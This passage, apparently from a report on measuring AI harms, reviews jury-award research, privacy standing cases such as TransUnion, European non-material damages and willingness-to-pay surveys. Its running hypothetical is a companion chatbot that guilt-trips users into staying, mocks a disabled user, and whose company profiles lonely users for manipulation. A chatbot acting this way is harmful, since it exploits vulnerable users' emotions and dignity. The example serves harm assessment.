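Real awards are harder to interpret because no two cases have the same facts. Sunstein and colleagues cite a study by Randall Bovbjerg and colleagues in which injury severity explained only 40% of the variation in awards for pain and suffering. Schkade and colleagues cite a study by David Leebron in which objective factors left as much as 40% of the variation unexplained. The two findings are compatible, since severity is only one objective factor. Some of the unexplained variation may come from relevant facts the researchers did not record, such as how well a victim recovered.

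Other research on pain and suffering found that people with small losses tended to receive too much and people with large losses too little. Severity weights taken from such awards would understate the gap between mild and serious harms.

The evidence closest to dignitary harm comes from sexual harassment cases, and it is less encouraging. Judy Shih and Cass Sunstein examined all reported cases and could not connect compensatory or punitive awards to the case features that might be expected to explain them.

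Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues, by contrast, found that real punitive awards are fairly predictable, largely from the compensatory award in the same case, when measured on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, going from $100,000 to $1 million counts the same as going from $1 million to $10 million, because both are tenfold increases. Sunstein and colleagues accept the finding but reply that plaintiffs and defendants "live in a world of dollars, not of log dollars." A prediction that is close on a logarithmic scale can still be wrong by millions of dollars.

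Differences between the cases explained 10% of the variation in mock juries' dollar awards, but 54% of the variation in the logarithms of those awards, about the same as the 53% for punishment ratings. A few enormous awards dominate the dollar figures and make juries look more random than they are. Schkade and colleagues described 94% of the variation in dollar awards as "random noise", but that figure is misleading as a measure of how much juries know. An assessor working from awards should use medians or logarithms instead of average dollar awards.

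Even so, taking logarithms does not remove the 25-fold range in awards among juries that chose the same rating. Eisenberg's method also needs a compensatory award to start from. The experiments fixed this at $200,000 in every case, so it could not explain why the juries' awards differed. When someone has been humiliated but has no medical bills or lost wages, jurors don't know how to set the compensatory award itself.

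### Other objections to the experiments

Feigenson questions whether a correlation of 0.42 is weak, since it is about as high as the correlation between US law school admission test scores and first-year grades. Perfect consistency is also an unrealistic standard for complex judgements, and a scale with a fixed top and bottom naturally produces more agreement than one without. These points are a fair defence of juries, but they give less support for using one verdict as a severity weight, because an assessor may multiply that weight by a million events.

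The experiments also covered only personal injury cases, most of them involving faulty products. Feigenson cites a study of four US counties from 1985 to 1994 in which business disputes accounted for 47% of punitive awards, intentional wrongs for 36%, and product liability for less than 5%. Sunstein and colleagues acknowledge that people might agree less about sexual harassment or race discrimination. They expect different groups to rank such cases similarly even if one group judges all of them more harshly, but they did not test this.

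This is the most serious objection for AI risk assessment. In Google DeepMind's study, experts and lay people showed almost no agreement about which borderline replies were manipulative, and they may agree no better on how bad those replies are. Before using this method, an assessor would need to repeat the Texas experiment with cases of manipulation and indignity.

Exxon paid for both experiments while it was in court over punitive damages for the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and evidence that juries are erratic suited its interests. The researchers say that Exxon bears no responsibility for their analysis or conclusions. Feigenson judged the work on its merits and found the results reliable, but he thought the researchers sometimes presented them in a way that favoured their case against juries.

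The Arizona results closely matched those from Texas, but the same team ran both studies with the same funder. Separate work by Michael Saks and colleagues supports the idea that jurors lack a reference point. When they gave mock jurors the average award for an injury, the range containing 80% of awards, or four examples of similar cases, the variation in awards for pain and suffering fell sharply.

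### Rating first and converting afterwards

Sunstein and colleagues propose that juries should judge how serious a case is and leave the dollar amount to a formula. The procedure would work as follows:

1. Researchers write a set of standard cases for one area of law, from mild to extreme. A large sample of the public rates how much punishment each deserves, and another sample says how many dollars each deserves.
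2. Researchers fit a formula that links the ratings to the median dollar amounts. In the Texas study, this was a power function, award = *a* × rating^*b*, with separate versions for medium and large companies.
3. A jury rates the new case on the same scale. Alternatively, it compares the case with each of about ten standard cases, and its rank is one more than the number it considers less serious.
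4. The court converts the rating or rank into money. Researchers repeat the survey every five years or so, in case public attitudes have changed.

The researchers prefer ranking to rating because people find it easier to compare cases than to give meaning to a number. But a jury might reject the order of the standard cases. The result also depends on which standard cases are chosen. If most of them are shocking, a moderately bad new case will rank low and receive a small award.

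They tested the rating version on the Texas data by measuring how far simulated juries' awards were from the median award of everyone who had judged the same case. Converted ratings were closer to that median than direct dollar awards in 25 of the 28 case versions, and in the typical version direct awards had more than twice the error. In the pill case with a medium-sized company and a severe injury, where the median award was $1 million, the typical error fell from about $913,000 to $402,000. However, the researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same cases, so the improvement would probably be smaller for new cases.

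The *Vento* bands for injury to feelings already give British tribunals a reference point that American juries lack, although the Court of Appeal chose the amounts without surveying the public.

### The value judgement inside the formula

Converting ratings to dollars with the formula removes most of the variation that arises because jurors attach different meanings to a dollar, but the resulting amounts may still be wrong. Someone still has to choose the exponent *b*, which determines how quickly the award rises with the rating.

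Suppose a panel rates the severity of the companion chatbot's guilt trips as 1 out of 6 and that of its mocking replies as 4. If *b* is 3, one mocking reply counts as much as 4³ = 64 guilt trips. If *b* is 5, it counts as much as 4⁵ = 1,024. There are 500 guilt trips for every mocking reply, so with the same ratings, guilt trips do more total harm if *b* is 3 and mocking replies do more if *b* is 5.

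The Arizona results offer one possible answer. The median award was $22,500 among juries that gave a punishment rating of 1 and $825,000 among those that gave a 4, about 37 times as much. But the awards were meant to punish large companies for physical injuries, and there is no obvious reason why the same ratio should apply to insults from a chatbot.

The multiplier *a* determines how many dollars of stolen savings equal one mocking reply, so it matters only when an assessor compares guilt trips or mockery with a financial loss.

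Sunstein and colleagues suggest that either the public or a panel of experts could provide the conversion. Using the public's dollar amounts keeps the decision democratic, but the conversion would then reproduce any prejudice in those amounts. If most people thought sexual harassment was trivial, every victim would receive too little. Experts might know more about how a fine affects a company, but they could not use that knowledge to judge how much worse it is to be mocked than to be manipulated.

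## When courts accept a privacy injury without financial loss

An assessor must decide which harms to count before weighting their severity. US federal courts make a similar decision through standing, the requirement that a person show a real injury before a court will hear the case. Someone without standing gets no trial and no damages, so collections of awards contain no figures for injuries that judges refused to recognise. An assessor who relies on these collections could mistake a missing figure for a harm of zero.

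Privacy cases help show which intangible harms judges accept as injuries. Companies often collect or mishandle data about people who lose no money and may never find out, much as a chatbot can manipulate people who never notice.

### Spokeo and the concrete injury

The US Constitution limits federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies". The Supreme Court takes this to mean that the plaintiff must have suffered an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling is likely to remedy. The injury must be particularised, meaning it affects the plaintiff personally, and concrete, meaning it is real and not abstract.

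In *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court treated "particularised" and "concrete" as separate requirements for an injury. Spokeo, a data broker, had published a profile of Thomas Robins as a married, affluent man in his 50s with a graduate degree. None of this was true, and Robins was 29, as Fortune (2016) reported. He sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law on the accuracy and privacy of consumer reports. An appeals court let the case go ahead because Spokeo had violated Robins's own rights under the Act. The Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to two, that this made the injury particularised but not necessarily concrete. For example, a company that publishes the wrong zip code for someone might break the law without hurting anyone.

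The justices accepted that an intangible harm can be concrete. They said judges should look to history and the views of Congress to decide whether a particular harm qualifies, but a law that lets people sue does not by itself make a harm concrete. The case went back to the appeals court, which ruled for Robins again in 2017. It held that spreading false information in consumer reports can itself be a concrete harm, according to *Standing and Privacy Harms* (Solove and Citron, 2021).

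### TransUnion and the alert that stayed in the file

Five years after *Spokeo*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) that whether an intangible injury is enough to sue over depends mainly on whether it resembles a harm that American courts have traditionally recognized. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold businesses a service that checked customers against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people as potential matches.

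In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a Nissan in Dublin, California. The dealer ran a credit check, saw an alert on it and refused to sell him the car. His wife bought it in her own name, and Ramirez later cancelled a trip to Mexico. He sued TransUnion on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files, and a jury found that the company had wilfully broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

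Both sides agreed before the trial that, over seven months, TransUnion had sent potential creditors reports containing the alert for 1,853 of these people, including Ramirez, and none for the other 6,332, or 77% of the class. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 could sue over the inaccurate files.

The majority compared the injury to defamation. In its view, telling a business that someone may be a terrorist is close enough to a defamatory statement, even though "potential match" was misleading and not strictly false. But defamation requires the statement to reach a third party, so the majority likened an alert in an internal file to a defamatory letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer.

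This changed the number of people eligible for damages but not the amount per person. At the roughly $4,900 per person that the appeals court had approved, 8,185 people would receive about $40 million in total, while 1,853 people would receive about $9 million.

The 6,332 class members also argued that they had been at risk because TransUnion could have sent out the alerts at any time. The majority compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver, arrives safely and so has no grounds to sue. There was also no evidence that the 6,332 knew about the alerts, so many of them would have first learned of their injury when they were compensated for it. The majority left open whether distress about a known risk could be enough to sue.

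Some of the 6,332 people may also have been harmed. The claim covered 46 months, but the numbers both sides agreed on covered only seven. The plaintiffs argued that people usually ask for their credit file when they are planning a purchase or loan, so TransUnion had probably sent out many more alerts in the other 39 months. The majority called this a serious argument but held that the plaintiffs' lawyers should have proved it, for instance by contacting the people concerned. An assessor who borrows the Court's test should therefore record such cases as unproven rather than score them as zero.

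### Tracking and data sharing in 2025 and 2026

Appeals courts have since applied the test to session replay, software that records a visitor's clicks, scrolling and typing so a website's owner can play the visit back. In *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, heard the case of a woman who had browsed a pet-supplies website. At most, Microsoft's software had recorded which products interested her and the name of her street. She sued under a Pennsylvania wiretapping law and for invasion of privacy.

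The judges compared the recording to a shop assistant watching customers to see which aisles are popular. They contrasted it with a textbook example of intrusion, in which a neighbour spends two weeks photographing someone's bedroom through a telescope. They also rejected a general right to privacy. American courts have traditionally recognised four separate privacy wrongs: intruding on someone's seclusion, publicising their private life, appropriating their name or likeness, and portraying them in a false light. A plaintiff has to show that her experience resembles a specific wrong of this kind.

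The Third Circuit, which hears appeals from Pennsylvania, reached similar results in four cases. In the first, *Cook v. GameStop*, it held that merely tracking browsing time and clicks causes no concrete injury, as Maatman, Sheridan and Noelle explain in *What The Click?*. The most informative is *In re BPS Direct* (2026), because the court found that only some plaintiffs were injured, even though the software and the retailers' websites were the same. It dismissed the claims of six plaintiffs who had only browsed. The other two had bought something and said the software captured their payment details, which was enough for a concrete injury, according to Duane Morris' *Third Circuit Draws a Standing Line in Session Replay Cases* (2026).

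| Case | Decided | What the software recorded | Could the plaintiffs sue in federal court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook v. GameStop | August 2025 | Browsing time and clicks | No |
| Popa v. Microsoft | August 2025 | Products viewed, street name | No |
| Popa v. Harriet Carter Gifts | March 2026 | Routine browsing | No |
| BPS Direct, six plaintiffs | May 2026 | Browsing without a purchase | No |
| BPS Direct, two plaintiffs | May 2026 | Payment details | Yes |
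| Smidga v. Spirit Airlines | May 2026 | Text entries, clicks, location | No |

*Third Circuit Holds That Unauthorized Collection Of Credit Card Information* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2026) describes BPS Direct as creating a split between courts. But the decision is at least compatible with the Microsoft case, where the judges had said that tracking might be offensive if it involved sensitive medical or financial information.

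Courts seem to give more weight to what tracking software records than to how much tracking takes place. In August 2026, a California federal court dismissed a case about more than 150 tracking tools on a health insurer's website because they collected only generic browsing information, according to Baker Donelson's *No Sensitive Data, No Standing*. Mondaq's *Website Tracking Claims Find Very Low Threshold for Article III Standing* describes a New York case in which a judge found earlier decisions divided and let a claim against CNN continue. The trackers in that case belonged to data brokers that could identify individual visitors.

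A profile assembled from many small observations is harder to classify. In 2020, the Ninth Circuit let Facebook users sue the company for tracking their browsing after they logged out and compiling the data into profiles that it sold to advertisers. The judges in the Microsoft case criticised some of the reasoning in that decision but did not overrule it, and noted that Facebook had collected data regardless of its sensitivity. Deception may also matter. According to the National Law Review, the Third Circuit distinguished the Spirit Airlines case from earlier privacy cases that involved alleged deception. A company that secretly profiles users while promising not to may therefore be easier to sue than one that does so openly.

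Courts also disagree about how closely a harm must resemble an older wrong. Some require it to satisfy every element of that wrong. Others, including the Third Circuit, require only the same kind of harm. The difference would matter for manipulation, which might be compared to fraud. Fraud generally requires a false statement, reliance on it and a resulting loss. "You're leaving already?" is not a false statement and usually causes no such loss, so a strict court would probably reject the comparison. A more flexible court might still consider whether the user suffered the kind of harm that fraud law addresses.

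A privacy claim that fails for lack of standing in federal court may still continue in state court. The Third Circuit sent the claim against Harriet Carter Gifts back to a state court, according to Mealey's *Web Tracking Wiretap Case Remanded To State Court For Lack Of Standing* (2026). The constitutional standing requirement for federal courts does not bind state courts, so a judge there could still decide whether the company broke Pennsylvania's wiretapping law.

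### Theories of privacy harm

Ryan Calo's influential paper *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011) divides privacy harm into subjective and objective harm. Subjective harm is the perception of unwanted observation, with the anxiety or embarrassment it brings. Objective harm is the unexpected or forced use of information about a person against that person. Ramirez suffered objective harm when the dealer turned him away. Someone who opened TransUnion's letter and felt watched would have suffered subjective harm. A person who never heard of the alert, and whose report went to nobody, would have suffered neither, although TransUnion might still have violated their rights.

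Solove and Citron take a broader view of harm. They describe the false alerts as a "data quality harm", because errors in a record can change what people do before anyone else reads it. A person who knows that their credit file contains a terrorist alert may decide not to apply for a job or a loan, since the opportunity will probably be gone by the time the company corrects the file. That person has lost a chance even though no third party has seen the alert. Their longer article, *Privacy Harms*, lists manipulation as a harm to people's autonomy.

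That example helps only people who know about the alert. For the rest, Solove and Citron mainly argue that the majority misunderstood the history it appealed to. American courts recognised the privacy wrongs gradually after an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, mostly in the twentieth century. Solove and Citron ask how a judge can tell which newer wrongs are not traditional if such recent ones are. One of the privacy wrongs, intrusion upon seclusion, has never required anyone to pass the information on. The majority listed it as a recognised injury but still required disclosure in TransUnion's case.

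This last criticism is only partly fair. The majority required disclosure because the plaintiffs had compared their injury to defamation, which also requires it. Intrusion would have been an awkward comparison, since a credit agency is allowed to keep credit files and the plaintiffs' complaint was that theirs were wrong. Still, the criticism shows that the outcome of a case can depend heavily on which older wrong the lawyers choose for comparison.

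Justice Thomas, dissenting, argued that courts had traditionally asked whose right the defendant had violated. If a law created a duty to a particular person, that person could sue over a breach without proving further damage. A 1790 copyright law, for instance, let authors collect damages even if they could not show a financial loss. TransUnion owed its duties of accuracy and disclosure to each consumer separately, so on this view all 8,185 had standing. Thomas also asked whether a racial slur in someone's credit report would count as an injury, and doubted that judges could sort such cases without making policy.

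Justice Kagan joined this dissent but disagreed with it on one point, accepting that a plaintiff needs a concrete injury as well as a violation. She objected that the majority was expanding the courts' power by turning away people whom Congress had allowed to sue. She also did not think it speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one.

Cocito, Marquenie and De Hert question preset categories of harm in *Risk, Harm and Damage as Preset Rational Categories in AI Literature* (2024). They draw on the philosopher John Dewey, who held that people feel a situation is wrong before they can define the problem. If regulators look only for forms of harm they already recognise, they may overlook what worries people. Any test based on resemblance to older wrongs has this weakness. But the critique gives an assessor little help with counting harms, because a feeling that something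 is wrong doesn't determine which events to include.

### Why courts want a limit

The majority defended its test with the example of a factory that pollutes land in Maine. A neighbour whose property it damages can sue, but a person in Hawaii cannot, even if Congress gives everyone in the country the right to damages by law. The majority argued that without a requirement of concrete harm, Congress could let almost anyone sue over almost any violation of federal law.

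Thomas's test would also exclude the person in Hawaii, because the factory owes its duty to the public rather than to her. The majority replied that Congress could avoid this limit by giving each person an individual right to clean air. In its view, Congress may provide legal protection against harms that already exist, but it may not "simply enact an injury into existence".

Another argument concerned who should enforce the law. Voters can hold government officials or their superiors responsible for which violations they pursue, but they have no such control over private plaintiffs and their lawyers, who stand to gain from large awards. Burns (2026), in *Post-Popa v. Microsoft, Courts in California Keep the Standing Bar High*, welcomes the Microsoft decision because it lets website owners end weak cases before paying for the costly exchange of evidence in a class action. The Washington Legal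 Foundation, which published the article, had filed a brief supporting the defendants in that case.

Most of these reasons do not apply to risk assessment. A developer who counts a harm isn't taking power from Congress or inviting lawsuits from strangers. But the worry about creating injuries by definition still applies. Google DeepMind's researchers looked for eight manipulative cues. If another company used a list of 50, it would probably record more violations in the same conversations, even though users would be no worse off. An assessor who counts violations therefore has to justify each item on the list.

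### Non-material damage in Europe

European law allows more claims but still requires proof. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to compensation for "non-material" as well as material damage. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in May 2023, in a case against Austria's postal service, which had used an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies. One man claimed €1,000 because he was upset to learn that the service had linked him to a particular party, although it had not shared the estimate with anyone.

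The Court of Justice held that breaking the GDPR does not in itself entitle anyone to compensation. A claimant has to show that the breach caused damage. But national courts cannot require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness, so even mild distress can qualify. In December 2023, the Court added that fear of future misuse of personal data can count as damage if the fear is well founded.

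In both the Austrian case and *TransUnion*, a company attached an unwelcome label to someone and kept it in its own files. The US majority treated the lack of disclosure to third parties as decisive, while the Court of Justice looked for an effect on the person. The Austrian claimant could at least describe an effect, because he had found out about the label.

In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data, even briefly, can be damage in itself, without proof of misuse or of any particular fear. The case arose after strangers used Facebook's contact search to collect data on hundreds of millions of users and then published it. The judges suggested that about €100 might be appropriate compensation for the loss of control alone.

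British courts have been more cautious. In Lloyd v. Google (2021), a consumer campaigner sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had secretly tracked. He suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. The UK Supreme Court rejected the claim. The data protection law of the time required proof of financial loss or distress, and a claimant could not avoid that requirement by seeking a uniform sum for everyone's loss of control.

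In August 2025, the Court of Appeal made individual claims easier in Farley v. Paymaster. A pensions administrator had posted police officers' benefit statements to old addresses, and most of the officers could not show that a stranger had opened the envelope. The judges held that, even without such proof, the officers could claim for fear of misuse if the fear was well founded, and that there was no minimum level of seriousness.

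Awards vary widely. In 2022, the High Court awarded a politician £250 after prosecutors revealed in an email that they had received a file on him. English courts do compensate people for loss of control under a separate wrong, misuse of private information. In 2015, eight victims of phone hacking by Mirror Group Newspapers received between £72,500 and £260,250 each for that wrong. Journalists had listened to private voicemails, in some cases for years, so most of the difference from the £250 award probably reflects how serious the intrusion was.

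European regulators can act without waiting for damage. Under the GDPR, organisations must take stronger precautions when their use of data poses a greater risk to people's rights. *What could possibly go wrong?* (Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi, 2025) reports that authorities can punish a poor risk assessment even if nobody has claimed compensation, and that two Belgian airports were fined for this in 2022. The paper proposes a shared database of the "negative consequences" of using personal data, a category deliberately broader than risks to legal rights. Someone assessing an AI system could use it to see which harms to look for before deciding which ones count.

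### Three rules for what counts

The cases contain three different rules for counting an intangible harm:

- **Resemblance.** A harm counts if it is close enough to an injury that courts already recognise. This is the rule in *TransUnion*.
- **Consequences.** A harm counts if the person can show an actual effect, such as distress or a lost opportunity, however small. The Court of Justice takes this approach.
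- **Violation.** A harm counts as soon as someone breaks a duty owed to the person. Thomas defends this rule, and the German decision on loss of control comes close to it.

Suppose the company behind the companion chatbot analyses the conversations of all its one million users. For each user, it records how lonely they seem and which guilt-inducing reply would most likely keep them online. It then sends tailored replies to 100,000 of them. It has profiled the other 900,000 for manipulation but never targets them.

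Under the resemblance rule, the result for the 900,000 depends on which traditional wrong their injury is compared to. A profile that stays inside the company is like the letter in the drawer, so they have no injury similar to defamation. Intrusion is a better fit. Conversations about loneliness are much more private than a preference for one brand of dog food, and a court might treat a secret psychological profile like the Facebook profiles of 2020, but the users chose to tell the chatbot these things. Either way, the court would be judging the collection of the information. The company's plan to manipulate people would add little, because preparing to manipulate someone is not a traditional wrong.

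This rule also works poorly for indignity. If the chatbot mocks a disabled user in a private conversation, nobody else reads the insult, so it doesn't resemble defamation. An assessor who relied on resemblance alone might count a mildly false statement sent to a bank but leave out a cruel remark made only to the person it insults.

The consequences rule excludes users who never learn of the profile. If 2,000 of the 900,000 find out and can show distress, the count is 2,000. It would rise if a journalist exposed the practice, even though the company had done nothing new. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to conceal such practices. An assessor can reduce this problem by asking how users would react if they knew, but would then no longer be counting actual consequences.

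Under the violation rule, all 900,000 users count if some law or policy forbids the profiling. This is the easiest rule to apply because the number would come from the company's own records. But the assessor should put these users in a separate category for profiling rather than add them to the count of manipulative replies, because manipulation is a form of influence and nobody has yet tried to influence them.

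| Rule | Untargeted users who count | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | None or all 900,000 | Whether the profile is like an intrusion |
| Consequences | 2,000 | Who finds out and is distressed |
| Violation | 900,000 | Whether a rule forbids the profiling |

An assessor working before a product's release also has to consider what the company may do next. The *TransUnion* majority doubted that a risk alone could justify damages, but accepted that an imminent and substantial risk can justify a court order to prevent the harm. A release decision is closer to such an order than to an award of damages. If the company is likely to use a tenth of the remaining profiles next year, the assessor should expect 90,000 more people to receive tailored replies. Once those replies go out, the assessor should replace the forecast in the total with the actual number of recipients, so that no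 one is counted twice.

None of the three rules determines how much an unused profile matters. The German figure of €100 per person is the closest to a price, and would total €90 million for 900,000 people. That is probably too high here, because strangers had published the Facebook data, while the chatbot company did not share its profiles.

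## Asking people what they would pay to avoid a harm

Courts have put no price on most AI harms, and jury awards vary widely even for the same injury. Economists who study things without a market price, such as clean rivers, often ask people how much they would pay to avoid a harm (willingness to pay) or how much they would need to receive to put up with it (willingness to accept). These stated-preference methods can cover people who would never sue. The answers are also in money, so an assessor can divide one by another to get the ratio between two harms.

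Geistfeld (1995), in *Placing a Price on Pain and Suffering*, proposed using the same idea in court. Jurors would ask how much a reasonable person would have paid beforehand to eliminate the risk that caused the injury. Suppose a machine has a one in 10,000 chance of injuring its user, and a reasonable person would pay $20 to remove that risk. Together, 10,000 such people would pay $200,000 to prevent one expected injury, so the jury would award $200,000.

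It is easier to say what you would pay to avoid a small risk of injury than what sum would compensate you for the injury itself. A badly injured person may feel that no sum would be enough, whereas people often trade small risks for money. But dividing the payment by the probability of harm magnifies small differences. For a 1-in-10,000 risk, jurors who settled on $30 instead of $20 would award $100,000 more. The same would happen with chatbots. About one Claude conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for reality distortion. If users would pay one cent per conversation to remove that risk, each severe case counts as $13. At ten cents, it counts as $130. Few people have a settled view on whether the right figure is one cent or ten.

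### Contingent valuation

The oldest stated-preference method, contingent valuation, asks people whether they would pay a certain amount for a change that a survey describes. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, explains how to do it well. In outline, the researchers:

1. describe a problem and a plan that the government is considering, in terms that someone who did not finish high school can follow;
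2. explain that everyone would have to pay if the plan went ahead, usually through a tax or a utility bill;
3. ask each person to say yes or no to the plan at a single price, which they vary at random from person to person;
4. ask further questions to find out who did not believe the description;
5. estimate what people would pay from the share who said yes at each price.

The question resembles a vote on a ballot measure. Carson argues that people have good reason to answer truthfully if they think their answers might influence the government and know they could not avoid paying.

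Suppose researchers ask users of the companion chatbot whether they would support a rule that would ban guilt trips but add a fixed amount to everyone's monthly subscription. 80% say yes at $1, 50% at $5, 20% at $10, and 5% at $20. The median user would pay $5. For a cautious estimate of the average, the researchers can assume that the 30% who would accept $1 but not $5 would pay exactly $1, and treat the other groups the same way. The average is then $4.30. With one million users and one million guilt trips a month, each guilt trip would have a severity weight of $4.30.

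*Willingness to Pay for Basic Research* (Catalano, Florio and Giffoni, 2016) surveyed 1,022 university students in four European countries about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator whose discoveries may never have a practical use. Students said whether they would make a single payment of €30, and also chose whether to pay €0, €0.50, €1 or €2 a year for 30 years. The estimated average willingness to pay was €7.70, paid once.

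The annual amounts came from a physicist's remark that the laboratory running the accelerator costs each taxpayer a cup of coffee a year. Choosing prices around that figure may have influenced the answers, because a proposed price can anchor survey answers, as a proposed figure can anchor a jury. Some researchers ask a follow-up question at a higher price when someone says yes. This gives more information per person, but it can lower the estimated average, possibly because people take the first price as a sign of quality or think the second question is about a different plan.

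### Choice experiments

A contingent valuation survey usually prices one plan at a time. A discrete-choice experiment asks people to choose between products that differ in several ways, including price, so that researchers can value each feature separately. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) used one to value privacy. In June 2026, 1,999 American users of AI assistants each made six choices between two imaginary subscriptions, and could choose neither. The subscriptions differed in monthly price, whether people reviewed the user's conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

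Zou analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, which assumes that people choose the plan with the highest utility, meaning the one they value most:

utility = *b*₁ × review + *b*₂ × training + *b*₃ × sponsored answers + *b*₄ × price + *ε*

Each of the first three variables is 1 if the plan has the feature and 0 if it does not. The coefficients *b*₁ to *b*₄ show how much each feature, or each extra dollar, changes the plan's utility. The term *ε* is a random component that covers everything else affecting the choice. If *A* and *B* are the utilities of two plans without this random component, the model gives the probability of choosing plan A as:

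exp(*A*) / (exp(*A*) + exp(*B*))

The researcher finds the coefficients that best fit the choices people made. Dividing a feature's coefficient by the price coefficient converts it to dollars. Suppose the coefficient is −0.448 for human review and −0.04 for each dollar of monthly price. These numbers are invented, but they imply effects close to those Zou reports. Avoiding human review is then worth −0.448 / −0.04 = $11.20 a month. If two plans differ only in whether they include human review, 61% of people choose the one without it. If that plan costs $11.20 more a month, the two are equally popular.

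| Feature | Value of avoiding it, per month | For non-sensitive tasks | For highly sensitive tasks | Main reason for choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 | 29% |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | About the same | About the same | 16% |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 | 16% |

Respondents made each choice about a task they used AI for, and said how sensitive the task was. They valued avoiding human review about 60% more for highly sensitive tasks than for non-sensitive ones, and avoiding training about 80% more. Price was the main reason for 38% of choices.

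These figures give a ratio, which an ordinal scale cannot. The dollar value for human review is nearly four times the value for training, even though public debate has concentrated on training. But Zou, who works for a company called Profound, gives no margins of error for the dollar values, so the true ratio could be noticeably higher or lower. Zou also left the "neither" answers out of the model, so if someone rejected both plans because they objected strongly to human review, that answer would not have affected the estimate.

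The experiment also treated each feature as either present or absent, so it cannot show whether having one conversation read is a tenth as bad as having ten read. An assessor would need to know this before multiplying a dollar value by the number of conversations read. The experiment did not include manipulation. Sponsored answers come closest, but the $6.46 may reflect irritation or doubts about accuracy as well as dislike of hidden influence. To price guilt trips, a researcher would have to add a feature such as "tries to keep you talking when you say goodbye".

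### Bids with real money

Nobody in Zou's experiment had to pay for the plan they chose, but researchers can make such choices binding. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, offered 379 people a choice between writing a short article alone for $3 and writing it with help from ChatGPT for a random sum between $1.50 and $4.50. Participants then wrote the article the way they had chosen. On average, they were willing to give up $0.85 to have ChatGPT write the first draft.

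Another approach is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, a form of bidding that rewards honest answers. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) used it to measure how much American college students value TikTok and Instagram. A student first states the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks. A computer then generates an offer. If the offer is at least the student's minimum, the student deactivates the account and receives the full offer. Otherwise, the student keeps the account and gets nothing.

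Suppose four weeks without TikTok would be as bad for a student as losing $50. If she says her minimum is $80 and the computer offers $60, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she says $30 and the computer offers $40, the deal leaves her $10 worse off. Her answer affects whether she gets a deal but not how much the deal pays, so she does best by telling the truth.

Bursztyn and colleagues asked students to accept or reject a series of offers, instead of naming a number themselves, until this narrowed the minimum each student would accept to a $20 range. The researchers told students that they would carry out the deal with one randomly selected student at each university. When asked how demanding more would affect their chances of being paid, 87% of participants answered correctly.

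Researchers could use the same method to price guilt trips. Users could bid for a month with a version of the companion chatbot that doesn't protest when they leave, and the company could provide it. Measuring willingness to accept would be harder to justify ethically, because the researchers would have to pay some people to be manipulated.

### Hypothetical bias

People may say they would pay more than they really would, an error called hypothetical bias. Carson cites a review by James Murphy and colleagues of experiments in which some people had to pay and others only imagined paying. The median ratio of imagined to real payments was 1.35, and a few ratios were far higher. If Zou's respondents overstated every value by a factor of 1.35, avoiding human review would be worth about $8.30 a month instead of $11.20, but still nearly four times as much as avoiding training. If people exaggerate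 two intangible harms by a similar factor, hypothetical bias is a smaller problem when comparing those harms with each other than when comparing either with stolen money.

Carson replies that laboratory experiments in which researchers repeatedly tell people their answers have no effect are a poor guide to surveys that might influence a government. The economist Paul Samuelson even expected people to understate a public good's value to them in the hope that others would pay for it. In 616 comparisons from 83 studies, Carson and colleagues found that survey values were on average 11% lower than values inferred from behaviour, such as how far people travel to a fishing site.

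That evidence is reassuring about fishing trips, but there is no similar record of what people spend to avoid being manipulated through guilt. Researchers can still reduce the bias. Loomis (2014), in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys*, recommends designing the survey to limit it, and says that researchers can also adjust the results afterwards based on how certain people say they are of their answers.

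### Insensitivity to the size of the harm

If people would pay about as much to prevent a small harm as a large one, an assessor can't use their answers to price each event. In a survey by William Desvousges and colleagues, shoppers offered about the same amount to protect 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil. Critics concluded that people have a rough budget for the environment and offer that amount whatever they are asked.

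Carson points out that the survey also described these numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so the three losses may have seemed similarly small. When Michael Hanemann repeated the study with losses of 1% and 10%, people offered significantly more to prevent the larger one. Carson also found 30 tests in which separate groups valued different amounts of the same good and the amount affected their answers.

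However, passing such a test only requires people to value the larger good more, not proportionately more. In two of the best surveys, people offered almost twice as much for the larger good. A less than proportional increase can be reasonable, since people often care less about each additional unit. But the formula for expected harm gives every event the same weight. If users would pay $3 a month to avoid one guilt trip and $4 to avoid ten, each guilt trip counts as $3 in the first case and 40 cents in the second. An assessor should therefore ask about guilt trips at the frequency the chatbot actually produces them.

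Carson accepts that people often misunderstand low-probability risks, both in surveys and when making decisions about insurance, although diagrams can help. Such misunderstandings are a problem for Geistfeld's proposal, which relies on what people would pay to remove small risks.

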